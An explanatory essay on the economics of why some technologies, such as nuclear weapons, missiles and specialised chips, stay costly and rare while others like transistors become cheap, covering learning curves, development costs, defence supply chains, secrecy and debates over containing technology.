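# Why some technologies stay expensive and rare: small markets, specialised supply and state control

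## How costs fall as more is made

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945, and researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories built the first transistor, a small electronic switch now the basic part of every computer chip, in late 1947. Transistors became cheap and widespread. Laws (2018), in *13 Sextillion & Counting*, reports an industry analyst's estimate that manufacturers had shipped 13 sextillion of them (13 followed by 21 zeros) by 2018. Nuclear weapons stayed rare, and Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear-armed states with about 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026.

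One economic explanation is that costs fall when producers make something in large numbers, and some technologies never reach that scale because they have few buyers, a complex design, few suppliers or tight state control. Some people think instead that everything useful becomes cheap in time, and others that know-how and political choice matter more than price. Comparing these views requires knowing how costs usually change and what people mean when they say a technology is getting cheaper.

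### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an engineer at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published a paper reporting that the cost of building aeroplanes fell in a regular way as the total number built went up. Each time that total doubled, the labour needed for the next aircraft dropped by about 20%, so the eighth plane took about 80% of the labour of the fourth, and the hundredth about 80% of the labour of the fiftieth. According to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, the idea had already figured in military procurement for at least a decade, and Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve, the name that others gave it and that is still used.

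The rule now goes by the name of Wright's law:

C(n) = C1 × n^(-b)

C1 is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b is a positive constant that sets how steeply the cost falls. Wright used the average cost of all units so far, but cost analysts now more often use the cost of the nth unit, which follows a curve of the same form. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(-b). The learning rate is the share of the cost that disappears with each doubling, 1 - 2^(-b). For a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. Some authors put the minus sign inside the constant. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) does this when it applies the rule to fusion power plants, so its b is negative and its learning rate is written as 1 - 2^b.

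Costs fall with each doubling of total output, so the number of doublings matters much more than the number of units. Suppose the first unit costs $1,000 and the learning rate is 20%. The second unit then costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. Reaching the billionth unit takes about 30 doublings, and 0.8 to the power of 30 is about 0.0012, so that unit costs a little over a dollar.

At the same learning rate, a product with a smaller market might go from its 100th unit to its 10,000th. Total output rises a hundredfold, but that is only 6.6 doublings, so the cost falls to about 23% of what it was at the start. The next doubling, which would cut the cost by another 20%, takes another 10,000 units. If the makers sell 100 a year, that will take a century.

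### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, an American chip engineer who later co-founded Intel, said that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year without the chip costing more. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. The industry kept up that pace for the two decades to 2017, though the last generations in that period took longer because manufacturing had become more complex, according to *Silicon-based Josephson junction field-effect transistors enabling cryogenic logic and quantum technologies* (2025).

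Moore's original statement was about how many transistors fit on a chip. If a chip holds twice as many transistors and costs the same, the cost per transistor halves. Under the general form of Moore's law, which economists apply to any product, cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, fitted this form to 53 technologies, allowing the yearly rate to differ between them.

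Moore's law relates cost to the date, while Wright's law relates it to how much producers have made so far. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested both rules in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using cost and production records for 62 technologies. They fitted the rules to each record up to a past date, then checked the resulting forecasts against what came later. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind.

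Devendra Sahal had given the reason in 1979. If total output grows by the same percentage every year, every doubling takes the same number of years, so a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. If total output grows in proportion to e^(gt), where t is time in years and g is the growth rate, then under Wright's law cost falls in proportion to e^(-bgt), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of b times g. Nagy and his co-authors found that output grew roughly exponentially for almost every product in their data.

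The transistor is a good check on this. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated b at 0.849 and g at 0.582. Multiplying these gives 0.494, close to the yearly rate of 0.498 they measured directly. The table converts their estimates for the transistor and five other products into percentages.

| Product | Fall in cost per year | Growth in total output per year | Fall in cost per doubling |
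|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 44% |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 89% | 38% |
| Solar panels | 11% | 37% | 23% |
| Beer | 4% | 16% | 15% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 5% |
| Neoprene rubber | 2% | 1.5% | 63% |

Transistors had both a high learning rate and fast growth, with output doubling roughly every 14 months. Wind turbine output also grew fast, but each doubling lowered costs very little. Neoprene's 63% learning rate should be treated with some caution because total output grew by only about a fifth over the 13 years of data, so the effect of a full doubling had to be extrapolated. Learning rates for slow-growing products are often extrapolated in this way.

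The two laws give different forecasts once output grows more slowly, as solar output probably will. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at present growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. If solar costs keep to their yearly trend, a megawatt-hour will cost about $8 in 2050. Under Wright's law, with slower growth, it will cost $12 to $15.

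That is a modest gap, because even slower growth in solar power is still a lot of growth. For a product with few buyers the gap is enormous. Take again the product that sells 100 a year after the first 10,000. Wright's law gives a century for the next 20% fall in cost, while a Moore's law trend of 10% a year gives a little over two years. (Neither formula settles whether extra production causes the fall in cost or cheapness brings in the buyers.)

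Both laws also summarise past trends, which can stop. According to *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), Moore's law no longer governs how transistors shrink, though it is still useful as a yardstick. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that the cost per byte of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, has been flat for more than a decade. The 36% a year in the table comes from an earlier period.

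### Cost, price, entry and spread

When people say that a technology is getting cheaper, they may mean that its unit cost is falling. Unit cost is what the maker spends to produce one more, and it is the cost that Wright's law describes. Its parts do not always fall at the same rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the rest of the cost of building a wind farm, including installation and permits, has not fallen. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap the turbines get.

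Researchers usually see a product's selling price rather than its production cost. Lafond and colleagues would have preferred costs for their 51 products but often had only prices, and they warn that this biases the results whenever the two move at different speeds. This often happens, for example when a firm with no rivals holds its price while its costs fall, then cuts the price sharply once a competitor appears. Some semiconductor prices in the 1960s roughly followed this pattern, with long flat stretches followed by steep drops.

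Older types of chip are a current example. *Too cheap to matter* (2026) explains that they are extremely cheap to make because they come from long-established factories that need little or no new investment. Yet TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, plans to raise its prices on both older and advanced chips by up to 10% from the start of 2027. The rise may reflect higher costs, stronger demand or both, and a buyer cannot tell which from the price alone.

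Entry cost, which is what a newcomer must spend before it has its first working unit, can rise while unit cost falls. In May 1954 Texas Instruments brought out a silicon transistor at $2.50, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 10th*. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* puts the cost of making a billion transistors on a large AI chip at about $5.40 in one of TSMC's recent processes, or roughly half a millionth of a cent each. The first figure is a price and the second a manufacturing cost, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Over the same decades factories became vastly more expensive, and a leading-edge plant now costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025).

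Creative Strategies also thinks that unit cost, after a long fall, is now increasing for the newest chips, with the cost of a billion transistors rising to around $11 over three generations. That figure comes from the firm's own model, and the firm is more confident of the direction than of the amount. Even at $11 a billion, a transistor costs about a millionth of a cent, so anyone can buy some, but very few companies can afford to start making the newest ones.

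A lower cost per unit does not always mean that more people will have a technology. Billions of people own chips without being able to make them, and a handful of firms produce the best ones. No state sells nuclear weapons, so a state that wants its own has to make them, and the entry cost matters more to it than the cost of one more warhead.

A product can therefore become cheap without spreading, even when it is made in large numbers. If the entry cost is high and the makers refuse to sell, any savings stay with the makers. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2013) estimates that about 125,000 warheads have been built since 1945, about 97% of them by the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Both shared some knowledge with an ally, the United States with Britain and, for a few years, the Soviet Union with China, but neither offered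 warheads for sale.

A technology can also be widespread and expensive. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, tracked the cost of coal power in the United States from 1882 to 2006. The cost fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, then rose by 57% by 2006, mainly because plants became more expensive to build, partly because of pollution controls. Coal still produced about half the country's electricity. Power companies needed the electricity, already knew how to run the plants, and could pass much of the cost on to their customers.

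Governments worry about who has a technology mostly when it can do harm. Dual-use technology has both civil uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Transistors are an example, since similar chips can run a calculator or guide a missile, and American military and space programmes were among the first buyers of integrated circuits. An export control is a government rule that forbids selling listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or requires a licence to do so. It is meant to limit how many people or countries have the technology, and it affects unit cost only indirectly, by reducing the number of buyers.

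Proliferation here means the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or people. It does not include existing holders adding to what they have. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world's military stockpiles held about 130 more nuclear warheads in January 2026 than a year earlier, but this was not proliferation because the same nine states owned them.

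## The case that every useful technology becomes cheap and spreads

Many people who write about technology think scarcity is only an early stage. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI, makes this case in *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar. They think almost every foundational technology, from the plough to the aeroplane, follows one rule: "it gets cheaper and easier to use, and ultimately it proliferates, far and wide". In about 1997, an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, applied much the same idea to nuclear weapons. According to the essay, any technological task "becomes easier from the date of its introduction", and a nuclear weapons programme was by then only a medium-cost effort.

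The first person to make something has to find out whether it is possible, and usually tries several approaches that fail. Later makers can skip most of this work. Early car builders used steam engines, which were heavy and slow, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *The Coming Wave*. Nicolaus Otto then built a working four-stroke engine in 1876, and Carl Benz patented a car with an engine of that type in 1886. After that, a newcomer could start from Otto's design.

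The news that the atomic bomb worked was itself useful to other countries that wanted one. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Twelve years later the bomb had proved him wrong. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war, with help from spies in the American project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, citing the historian David Holloway, writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that it would have needed only another year or two without the spies. If that is right, even perfect secrecy would not have delayed the Soviet bomb for long.

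### Secrets and rediscovery

The next step in the argument is that knowledge gets out. People who have worked on a project change jobs, talk and publish, and others make the same discoveries independently. Bostrom works through this in a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes".

Rutherford's remark annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also realised that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but few other physicists would agree to stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret.

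Suppose he then persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. The physicists who could no longer work in their field would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. One might tell colleagues to impress them, another might publish because he thought the ban was wrong, and spies would take the secret abroad. Even without a leak, scientists in other countries would make the same discovery.

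It would be hard for the government to remove the materials instead, because civilisation depends on metal, pieces of glass would remain for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries before the police could seize them. In the more hopeful of Bostrom's two endings, many cities are destroyed or empty, glass and electricity are banned, and the police raid homes to enforce the ban.

Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), which is very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks the world was simply lucky that it is. His story gives good reasons to expect that a simple and important idea will get out, but no reason to expect that an expensive material will become cheap, because he assumes the materials are cheap.

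Bostrom does not claim that every technology ends up in everyone's hands. He leaves open whether anything as bad as the easy bomb remains to be invented, and the economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is heading that way. Bostrom also points out that the more harm a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation, so a very destructive weapon can be dangerous even while it is fairly slow and expensive to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might well survive, but if the same five people could make a germ that killed billions, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilisation.

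### Cheaper inputs and growing demand

The Hoover essay relies on a different mechanism. Once-exotic materials and processes become cheaper and turn up in ordinary commercial products, so weapon makers can get them more easily.

The best part of the argument is probably that a product with few buyers can still use inputs that larger markets have made cheap, as when a missile maker buys transistors. Under Wright's law, the main obstacle for such a product is that its output doubles slowly, so its cost falls slowly too. But its makers buy computers, machine tools and metals that other firms make in huge numbers for other customers, and they hire engineers whom universities train for every industry.

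In a more recent example from biology, Suleyman and Bhaskar report that the cost of sequencing a human genome (reading out its DNA) fell from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022, a fall of more than a millionfold, or about one halving a year. Machines that make DNA to order now cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a bench. At a seminar that Suleyman attended, a professor concluded from this that a single person probably has the means to kill a billion people. Others replied that a disease that deadly must be hard to create. Their objection was reasonable, because a low price for the machine does not make the rest of the work easy.

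Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a loop in which demand for an affordable product brings its cost down, and the lower cost brings in more buyers. Benz had sold only 69 cars by 1893 and 1,709 by 1900. Henry Ford brought out the Model T in 1908, and his moving assembly line made cars affordable for far more people. According to one estimate in the study guide, printing also cut the price of a book 340-fold, and European presses produced about 500 million books in the seventeenth century. The price of artificial light fell even further. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that the labour that bought 54 minutes of good light in the eighteenth century now buys more than 50 years of it.

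The loop depends on large numbers of people wanting to buy the product, as they did with all these things. For a product that only a handful of governments buy, such as nuclear warheads, the argument has to rest almost entirely on cheaper inputs.

### Containment and delay

If all these steps hold, restriction can only slow a technology's spread. Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". Their "containment problem" is the tendency of technology to spread widely and have effects nobody can predict or control. Thomas Edison, for instance, meant his phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most people wanted to play music on it.

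The historical evidence offered for this view is a series of failed bans. Elizabeth I tried to stop new knitting machines that threatened the knitting guilds, but mechanical looms later helped to start the Industrial Revolution. The Ottoman Empire banned the printing press, but Istanbul eventually got an officially approved one. Cryptography would also fit, since governments failed to keep it to themselves once ordinary computers could run it.

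Mechanize, an AI start-up that favours automating all human work, makes an even stronger version of the case. *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, but these "only delay the inevitable". The essay addresses two obvious counterexamples, the worldwide halt to human cloning and the near end of nuclear power in the United States, but maintains that people have much less control than they think. The Cosmos Institute, in a point-by-point reply, calls this belief closer to faith than to a law, and argues that people have steered technology before and may be able to do it again.

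One problem with the strong version of this claim is that it sets no date, so its supporters can always say that a technology that has not spread yet will do so later. Istanbul took about three hundred years to get its approved press, even though the Ottoman ban is supposed to show that restriction fails. Anyone trying to control a weapon would consider a delay that long a great success. Predictions of spread can also get the timing badly wrong. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that nuclear weapons would spread much faster than they have.

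The choice of examples is another problem. Suleyman and Bhaskar define a wave of technology as the global spread of a generation of inventions, built around one that has very many uses. Anything that stayed in a few hands is unlikely to count as a wave, or to come to mind when someone lists foundational technologies. A list of ploughs, pottery and phones therefore says little about how often useful inventions fail to spread. (The word "almost" in their rule does leave room for exceptions.)

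They discuss one exception at length, nuclear weapons, which they regard as partly contained. They attribute this to deliberate policy by the nuclear powers, helped by the weapons' extreme complexity and cost. This is a large concession, because it means that policy and cost can hold a technology back for eighty years, as people who reject the inevitability view have been saying. The Hoover essay makes a similar concession. It opens by observing that very few of the countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so, which means that a task can become easier without more countries choosing to do it.

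Suleyman and Bhaskar open the book with a chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible", but they end that chapter by insisting that it must be possible, because the dangers of AI and synthetic biology are too great. Bostrom gives a more practical reason to try containment. Even if people will eventually develop every dangerous technology, the order matters, because it is better to have the protection before the weapon. Some weapons may also need special equipment and training for their first few years, and during that time laboratories could screen the small number of people able to make them. Delay helps less if the protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, and Bostrom says it cannot solve that case alone.

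### When cheap inputs make a cheap product

The argument from cheaper inputs holds only for products that were expensive because of those inputs.

A hypothetical device costs $1,000 to make, with $900 spent on one specialised component and $100 on general inputs (computing, metal, machining and assembly). If the general inputs halve in price, the device costs $950, a saving of 5%. If they halve again, it costs $925. Even if they became free, the device would still cost $900.

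If a share s of a product's cost goes on general inputs, and the price of those inputs falls by a fraction f, the product's cost falls by s × f. For the device, s is 0.1 and f is 0.5, which gives the 5%. If general inputs made up 90% of the cost instead, the same halving would save 45%. Bostrom's imaginary bomb is the extreme case, with an s of 1, because it contains only ordinary materials. A real bomb also needs fissile material, which the Hoover essay accepts is still difficult for "not-very-competent governments" to obtain.

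A defender of the argument can fairly answer that the maker of the specialised component also uses computers, metal and engineers. Suppose that $500 of the $900 goes on ordinary inputs like these. Then s for the whole device is 0.6, and halving the price of those inputs saves 30%. But the remaining $400 may be the pay of a few people with a rare skill, or the profit of a supplier with no rivals, and cheaper computers need not reduce either. One therefore has to find out what the maker of a specialised component spends the money on, as well as knowing that the component is specialised.

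A better reply is that a different process may remove the component altogether. If someone finds a way to do the component's job for $150, the device costs $250 instead of $1,000, even if no other price changes. The transistor replaced the vacuum tube in this way. ENIAC, an early computer from 1945, contained 18,000 tubes and performed 300 operations a second. Cheaper glass and wire would not have made it practical to put billions of tubes into a phone.

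Fissile material could also become cheaper and more widespread. Bostrom gives the example of laser isotope separation, which uses lasers to enrich uranium. He warns that any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant to make weapons-grade material would weaken an important barrier to proliferation.

Nothing obvious in physics rules out a much cheaper way to build nuclear weapons. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares the energy a bomb releases with the price of electricity. A one-kiloton explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, which would cost roughly $50,000 as electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Nielsen concludes that energy does not make nuclear weapons expensive, and that some unknown physical or chemical process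 might have made them easy to build. The comparison is loose, because the energy a bomb releases is not the energy an enrichment plant uses, but it suggests that the expense comes from the methods people currently know, which can change.

General progress makes such a discovery more likely, since better lasers and computers make it cheaper to look for one. The market for reactor fuel also gives firms a reason to look, even though very few governments want to acquire bombs. But this claim is much weaker than the original one. The price of computing has fallen steadily enough to forecast, whereas nobody can forecast when someone will find an easy way to enrich uranium, or whether one exists. Bostrom advises researchers to stay away from laser enrichment, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not be worth the risk.

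## The case that small markets and specialised suppliers keep a technology expensive

Cheaper computers and metals help every manufacturer, but a firm has to pay for the design, the tools and the factory however few buyers it has. These costs add far more to the cost of each unit when a firm makes 20 than when it makes 20 million. A firm making so few may also rely on suppliers with no other customers. People who expect some technologies to stay expensive point to costs like these. They are making several arguments, and the evidence for some is better than for others.

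### Dividing up the cost of development

Wright's law leaves out what the maker spends before production starts, on research, design, testing and plant. If that spending is F and the maker builds N units, each unit has to carry F/N of it. The last unit, plus its share of the development bill, then costs:

F/N + C1 × N^(-b)

Suppose a new weapon costs $10 billion to develop, the first one costs $100 million to build, and the learning rate is 20%.

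| Units built | Share of development per unit | Cost of building the last unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $500 million | $38 million | $538 million |
| 2,000 | $5 million | $8.7 million | $13.7 million |
| 2 million | $5,000 | $0.94 million | $0.94 million |

In the run of 20, development makes up 93% of the total cost. The 20th weapon costs 62% less to build than the first, because the first doublings take so few units, but this saving has little effect on the total. With a learning rate of 30%, the total would still be $521 million, whereas halving the development bill would bring it down to $288 million.

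In the run of 2,000, building the weapon accounts for 63% of the total cost, but almost all the saving compared with the run of 20 comes from spreading the development cost over more units. Development becomes a negligible share of the cost only in the run of 2 million, where the cost of each weapon therefore depends on learning.

Ordering more weapons lowers the price of each one but raises the total cost. Including development, the run of 20 costs about $11 billion, the run of 2,000 about $35 billion and the run of 2 million about $2.8 trillion. A government that can use 2,000 weapons gets a hundred times as many for a little over three times the money, but one that needs only 20 is better off paying about half a billion dollars for each.

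### One buyer and a few sellers

A government is often the only customer for a weapon, which affects how many firms are willing to make it. According to the US Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of large aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s. Thirteen American firms made tactical missiles in 1990, but only three did by 1998.

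This is partly because new programmes are rare. A firm that loses one competition may have no other work for its designers and factories until the next, and keeping them idle for years can cost more than leaving the business. Firms also merged more when defence budgets were shrinking.

The choice of parts suppliers is even narrower. Loidolt's *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (2025) cites a study of 35 important munitions in which 98% of the critical components from lower-level suppliers had only one source. If one of those suppliers stops work, every production line that needs its part stops too.

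The Department of Defense acknowledges that studies have found no strong link between consolidation and higher programme prices, although a seller with no rivals would be expected to charge more. One possible reason is that a sole buyer also has bargaining power, because the seller has no other customer. The shortage of suppliers is therefore a better explanation for the fragility of weapons production than for the high price of weapons.

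### Orders that come in bursts

The Stinger is a shoulder-launched anti-aircraft missile that has been in American service since 1981. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States had not bought one for 18 years, and the programme had stopped and started seven times to fill foreign orders. Some seeker parts were no longer on sale, so engineers had to redesign them, and most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The Pentagon placed an order in May 2022, within 20 days of getting the money. Loidolt reports that the Pentagon did not expect the missiles before mid-2026.

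Cheap commercial parts can make this problem worse. Makers of ordinary electronics often discontinue a chip long before the missile that uses it is retired. The missile maker then has to buy enough chips in advance to last the missile's service life or pay for a redesign, which offsets some of the benefit of buying from a larger market.

Loidolt compared four munitions that the United States sent to Ukraine and found that output rose most for those it had been ordering before the war. Production of the PAC-3 MSE, an advanced interceptor for the Patriot air defence system, doubled. Production of the simpler Javelin anti-tank missile, whose line had been barely active, rose by only 14% between 2022 and 2024. The sample is small, and the figures measure how fast factories can increase output, not what each missile costs.

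A civil aircraft, the Lockheed L-1011, provides better evidence on cost. Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984, with annual output ranging from 4 to 42. The 112th plane needed about a sixth as much labour as the first, but the labour needed per plane then rose again. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, attributes much of the rise to experience lost as workers left, changed jobs within the company or got out of practice. The paper's best estimate is that the firm lost about 4% of its experience each month, leaving only 61% after a year.

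With forgetting, a small producer eventually stops making progress, whereas under the simple form of Wright's law it would keep learning slowly. If a plant makes q planes a month and loses 4% of its experience a month, its experience levels off at q/0.04, or 25 months of production. A plant making one plane a month will never have the experience of more than 25 planes, even if it runs for fifty years, while a plant making four a month levels off at 100. At the learning rate Benkard estimates once forgetting is included, 35% to 40%, the larger plant would need about 60% less labour per plane.

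Some research has found forgetting to be less important. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes research on labour strikes at the makers of two airliners, the L-1011 and the MD-80. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and then quickly returned to normal, apparently because the managers had stayed and still knew how to run production. This suggests that short interruptions do little lasting harm, but it is weak evidence about a line that has been idle long enough for its workforce to retire.

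The obvious remedy is to order steadily. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes agreements of up to seven years that the Pentagon has signed with missile makers to persuade them to invest in factories and equipment. Lockheed Martin won a contract in July 2026 that could reach $58.6 billion and requires the company to triple its annual output of PAC-3 MSE missiles by 2030. Much of the money for the wider plan still depends on Congress.

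### Buyers who want more performance

In 1979 Norman Augustine, an official at the Department of Defense, found that the price of a new American fighter aircraft had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. If this continued, he joked, by 2054 "the entire defense budget will purchase just one aircraft". CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* extends his data to the F-35, which cost an average of $140 million by 2016, and to the Next Generation Air Dominance fighter, a crewed aircraft then being planned, at an estimated $300 million. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, but military aircraft prices have also risen faster than inflation.

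An air force needs to beat the enemy's newest aircraft, so it tends to spend any savings on a better plane. RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) lists demands for stealth and lower weight among the causes of rising prices. A new model also adds development costs, and some of what the manufacturer learned from building the old one no longer applies. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of production tasks carried over between two versions of the L-1011 that Lockheed built in the same plants.

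According to the defence journalist Sandra Erwin, the RAND study found that smaller Pentagon orders do not explain why aircraft cost more, although they are the usual excuse. The study looked at aircraft that were already selling in modest numbers, so it does not rule out large savings from a run of millions. But it suggests that what the buyer asks for can matter more to the price than how many it orders.

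Augustine counted aircraft, though, and a modern fighter can do far more than an old one. But CSIS cites a 2009 study by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which found that cars and integrated circuits also improved hugely, with almost no growth in cost. Demand for performance therefore can't be the whole explanation. Car buyers can go to another maker if the price is too high, while the Pentagon has few sellers to choose from and often agrees to cover their costs and pay a fee on top.

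### Secrecy

*Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* explains that solar cells are much the same everywhere, so an improvement that one manufacturer finds can soon help the rest. State secrecy prevents improvements from spreading this way. It also keeps out newcomers, since a firm that is not allowed to see a design can't offer to build it more cheaply.

Suppose four countries each develop the weapon in the example above in secret and build 500. Each pays the full $10 billion development cost, or $20 million per weapon, and can learn only from the weapons it builds itself. The 500th costs $13.5 million to build, or $33.5 million including development. If the countries had shared one programme and built the same 2,000 weapons, the last would have cost $13.7 million including development.

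In 2024 the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that nuclear weapons are outliers because governments directly oversee an unusually large share of both the supply chain and the final demand. Most military technology comes from an open industrial base, with some secret knowledge in the last few steps. For example, nobody can turn electricity and jet engines into a B-2 bomber without the right engineers and blueprints, so the government doesn't need to control the whole electricity industry. Tabarrok was disputing a forecast that the American government would take over AI research in a new Manhattan Project.

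If Tabarrok is right, nuclear weapons are a poor guide to how other military technologies develop. The contrast with the bomber is convincing, because bomber makers can buy much of what they need from large commercial markets, while a nuclear weapons programme has to get its most important material from plants that governments own or watch closely. Nuclear weapons still have some connection to civil industry, since power stations also need uranium, and Tabarrok gives no figures for how much of each supply chain governments oversee.

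### Why ordinary computers became cheap

The opposite happened with computers. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg used the term "general purpose technology" for a product with so many uses that better versions keep attracting new buyers, whose money pays for further improvement. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) applies this idea to computer processors.

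In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for chips for a calculator. Intel designed a general-purpose processor that software could adapt to other jobs, rather than a chip that could only run that calculator, and released it in 1971. As processors improved, demand spread from the armed forces to businesses and households, until more than 2 billion personal computers were in use. Intel could then afford to spend $183 billion on research and factories in a decade. By one estimate, processors became about 400,000 times as powerful after 1971.

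Having many possible uses did not guarantee that a universal product would become the standard. In the 1910s the Hamilton-Beach company sold a universal electric motor for $11.50 that households could attach to several hand-powered appliances. It could have become the standard kitchen motor, but manufacturers built a different motor into each appliance. Thompson and Spanuth think the main difference was that processors gained performance per dollar much faster than motors did. A buyer with unusual computing needs could usually wait for the next universal processor, but cheap fan motors did not improve fast enough for anyone to expect the next year's model to handle a harder job such as crushing ice.

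The cycle can also reverse. Processor performance per dollar improved 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Over ten years, the faster rate gives a fiftyfold improvement and the slower one a doubling, according to the later journal version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. People had less reason to replace their computers, and began to keep them for five or six years instead of four. Meanwhile, the cost of a leading-edge chip factory was rising 11% a year and the chip market only 5%, which helped push most manufacturers out of the most advanced production.

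As universal processors improve more slowly, some buyers switch to chips designed for one kind of task. Their money no longer helps pay for better universal processors, so those processors improve even more slowly and more buyers leave. Thompson and Spanuth call this fragmentation. They expect some users to benefit from fast-improving specialised chips while others are stuck with processors that barely improve.

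### When a specialised chip pays

A specialised chip is faster from the start, but it costs more because fewer buyers share the cost of designing it. For the price of one specialised chip, a buyer could get several universal processors over time, each better than the last. Thompson and Spanuth calculate how many specialised chips a maker has to produce before those chips are the better choice.

They assume that each chip of either kind costs $50 to manufacture, that a universal processor carries another $50 of fixed costs, and that designing a specialised chip costs $30 million. Spread over 167,000 chips, the design cost is about $180 each, so a specialised chip costs $230 and a universal one $100. For the price of one specialised chip, a buyer could get 2.3 universal processors, which would provide about nine years of use if each lasted four years. If universal processors improve by 48%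 a year, their average performance over those nine years is about ten times what it was at the start. A specialised chip that starts out ten times as fast as a universal one and never improves is therefore about equally good.

The table gives the number of chips at which the two options break even, for different speed advantages.

| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Universal chips improve 48% a year | Universal chips improve 8% a year |
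|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |

When universal processors were improving quickly, even a specialised chip 100 times faster needed a market of 83,000 units to be worth its cost. Once progress slowed, a chip only twice as fast could be worth its cost at about that volume.

The smallest numbers are hard to take literally. At 15,000 chips, each one costs as much as 20 universal processors, so the formula compares them over about 82 years of use, far longer than anyone keeps a computer chip. The general result, that a specialised product needs fewer buyers when its general-purpose rival is improving slowly, is more believable.

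The model also leaves out the cost of rewriting software. At $11 a line, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million, which is small next to the $30 million for the chip. Rewriting Microsoft Office, with about 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million.

Some users have no good option. Databases have plenty of buyers, but many database calculations have to happen in order. If someone makes two $100 withdrawals from an account with $125 in it, a chip that checks both at once may wrongly approve both. Climate modellers could benefit from special hardware, but there are too few of them to pay for it. Thousands of small users might together have enough demand but fail to organise a joint order. A cloud computing company can solve this by buying the chips and renting them out.

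A technology with few buyers can also escape the small-market problem if it shares a specialised product with a bigger group of users, or if its own market grows. Graphics chips were already in almost every computer when AI researchers found that the chips were good at training neural networks, so the researchers did not have to finance a new one. Demand from AI later grew so much that Google spent tens of millions of dollars designing its own AI chip.

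### Cheaper methods and expensive weapons

A product with few buyers does not necessarily stay expensive. Most of the cost of a small run is development, so a cheaper way of developing the product can save more than decades of production experience. If developing the weapon in the first example had cost $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the 20th would have cost $88 million instead of $538 million, with no extra buyers and no faster learning.

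SpaceX spent $400 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket and the smaller Falcon 1 before it. NASA later put the Falcon 9's specifications into the model that it and the Air Force used to estimate costs. It got almost $4 billion for a normal government programme and $1.7 billion for a more commercial approach. CSIS concludes that the people setting cost targets had not imagined that such savings were possible.

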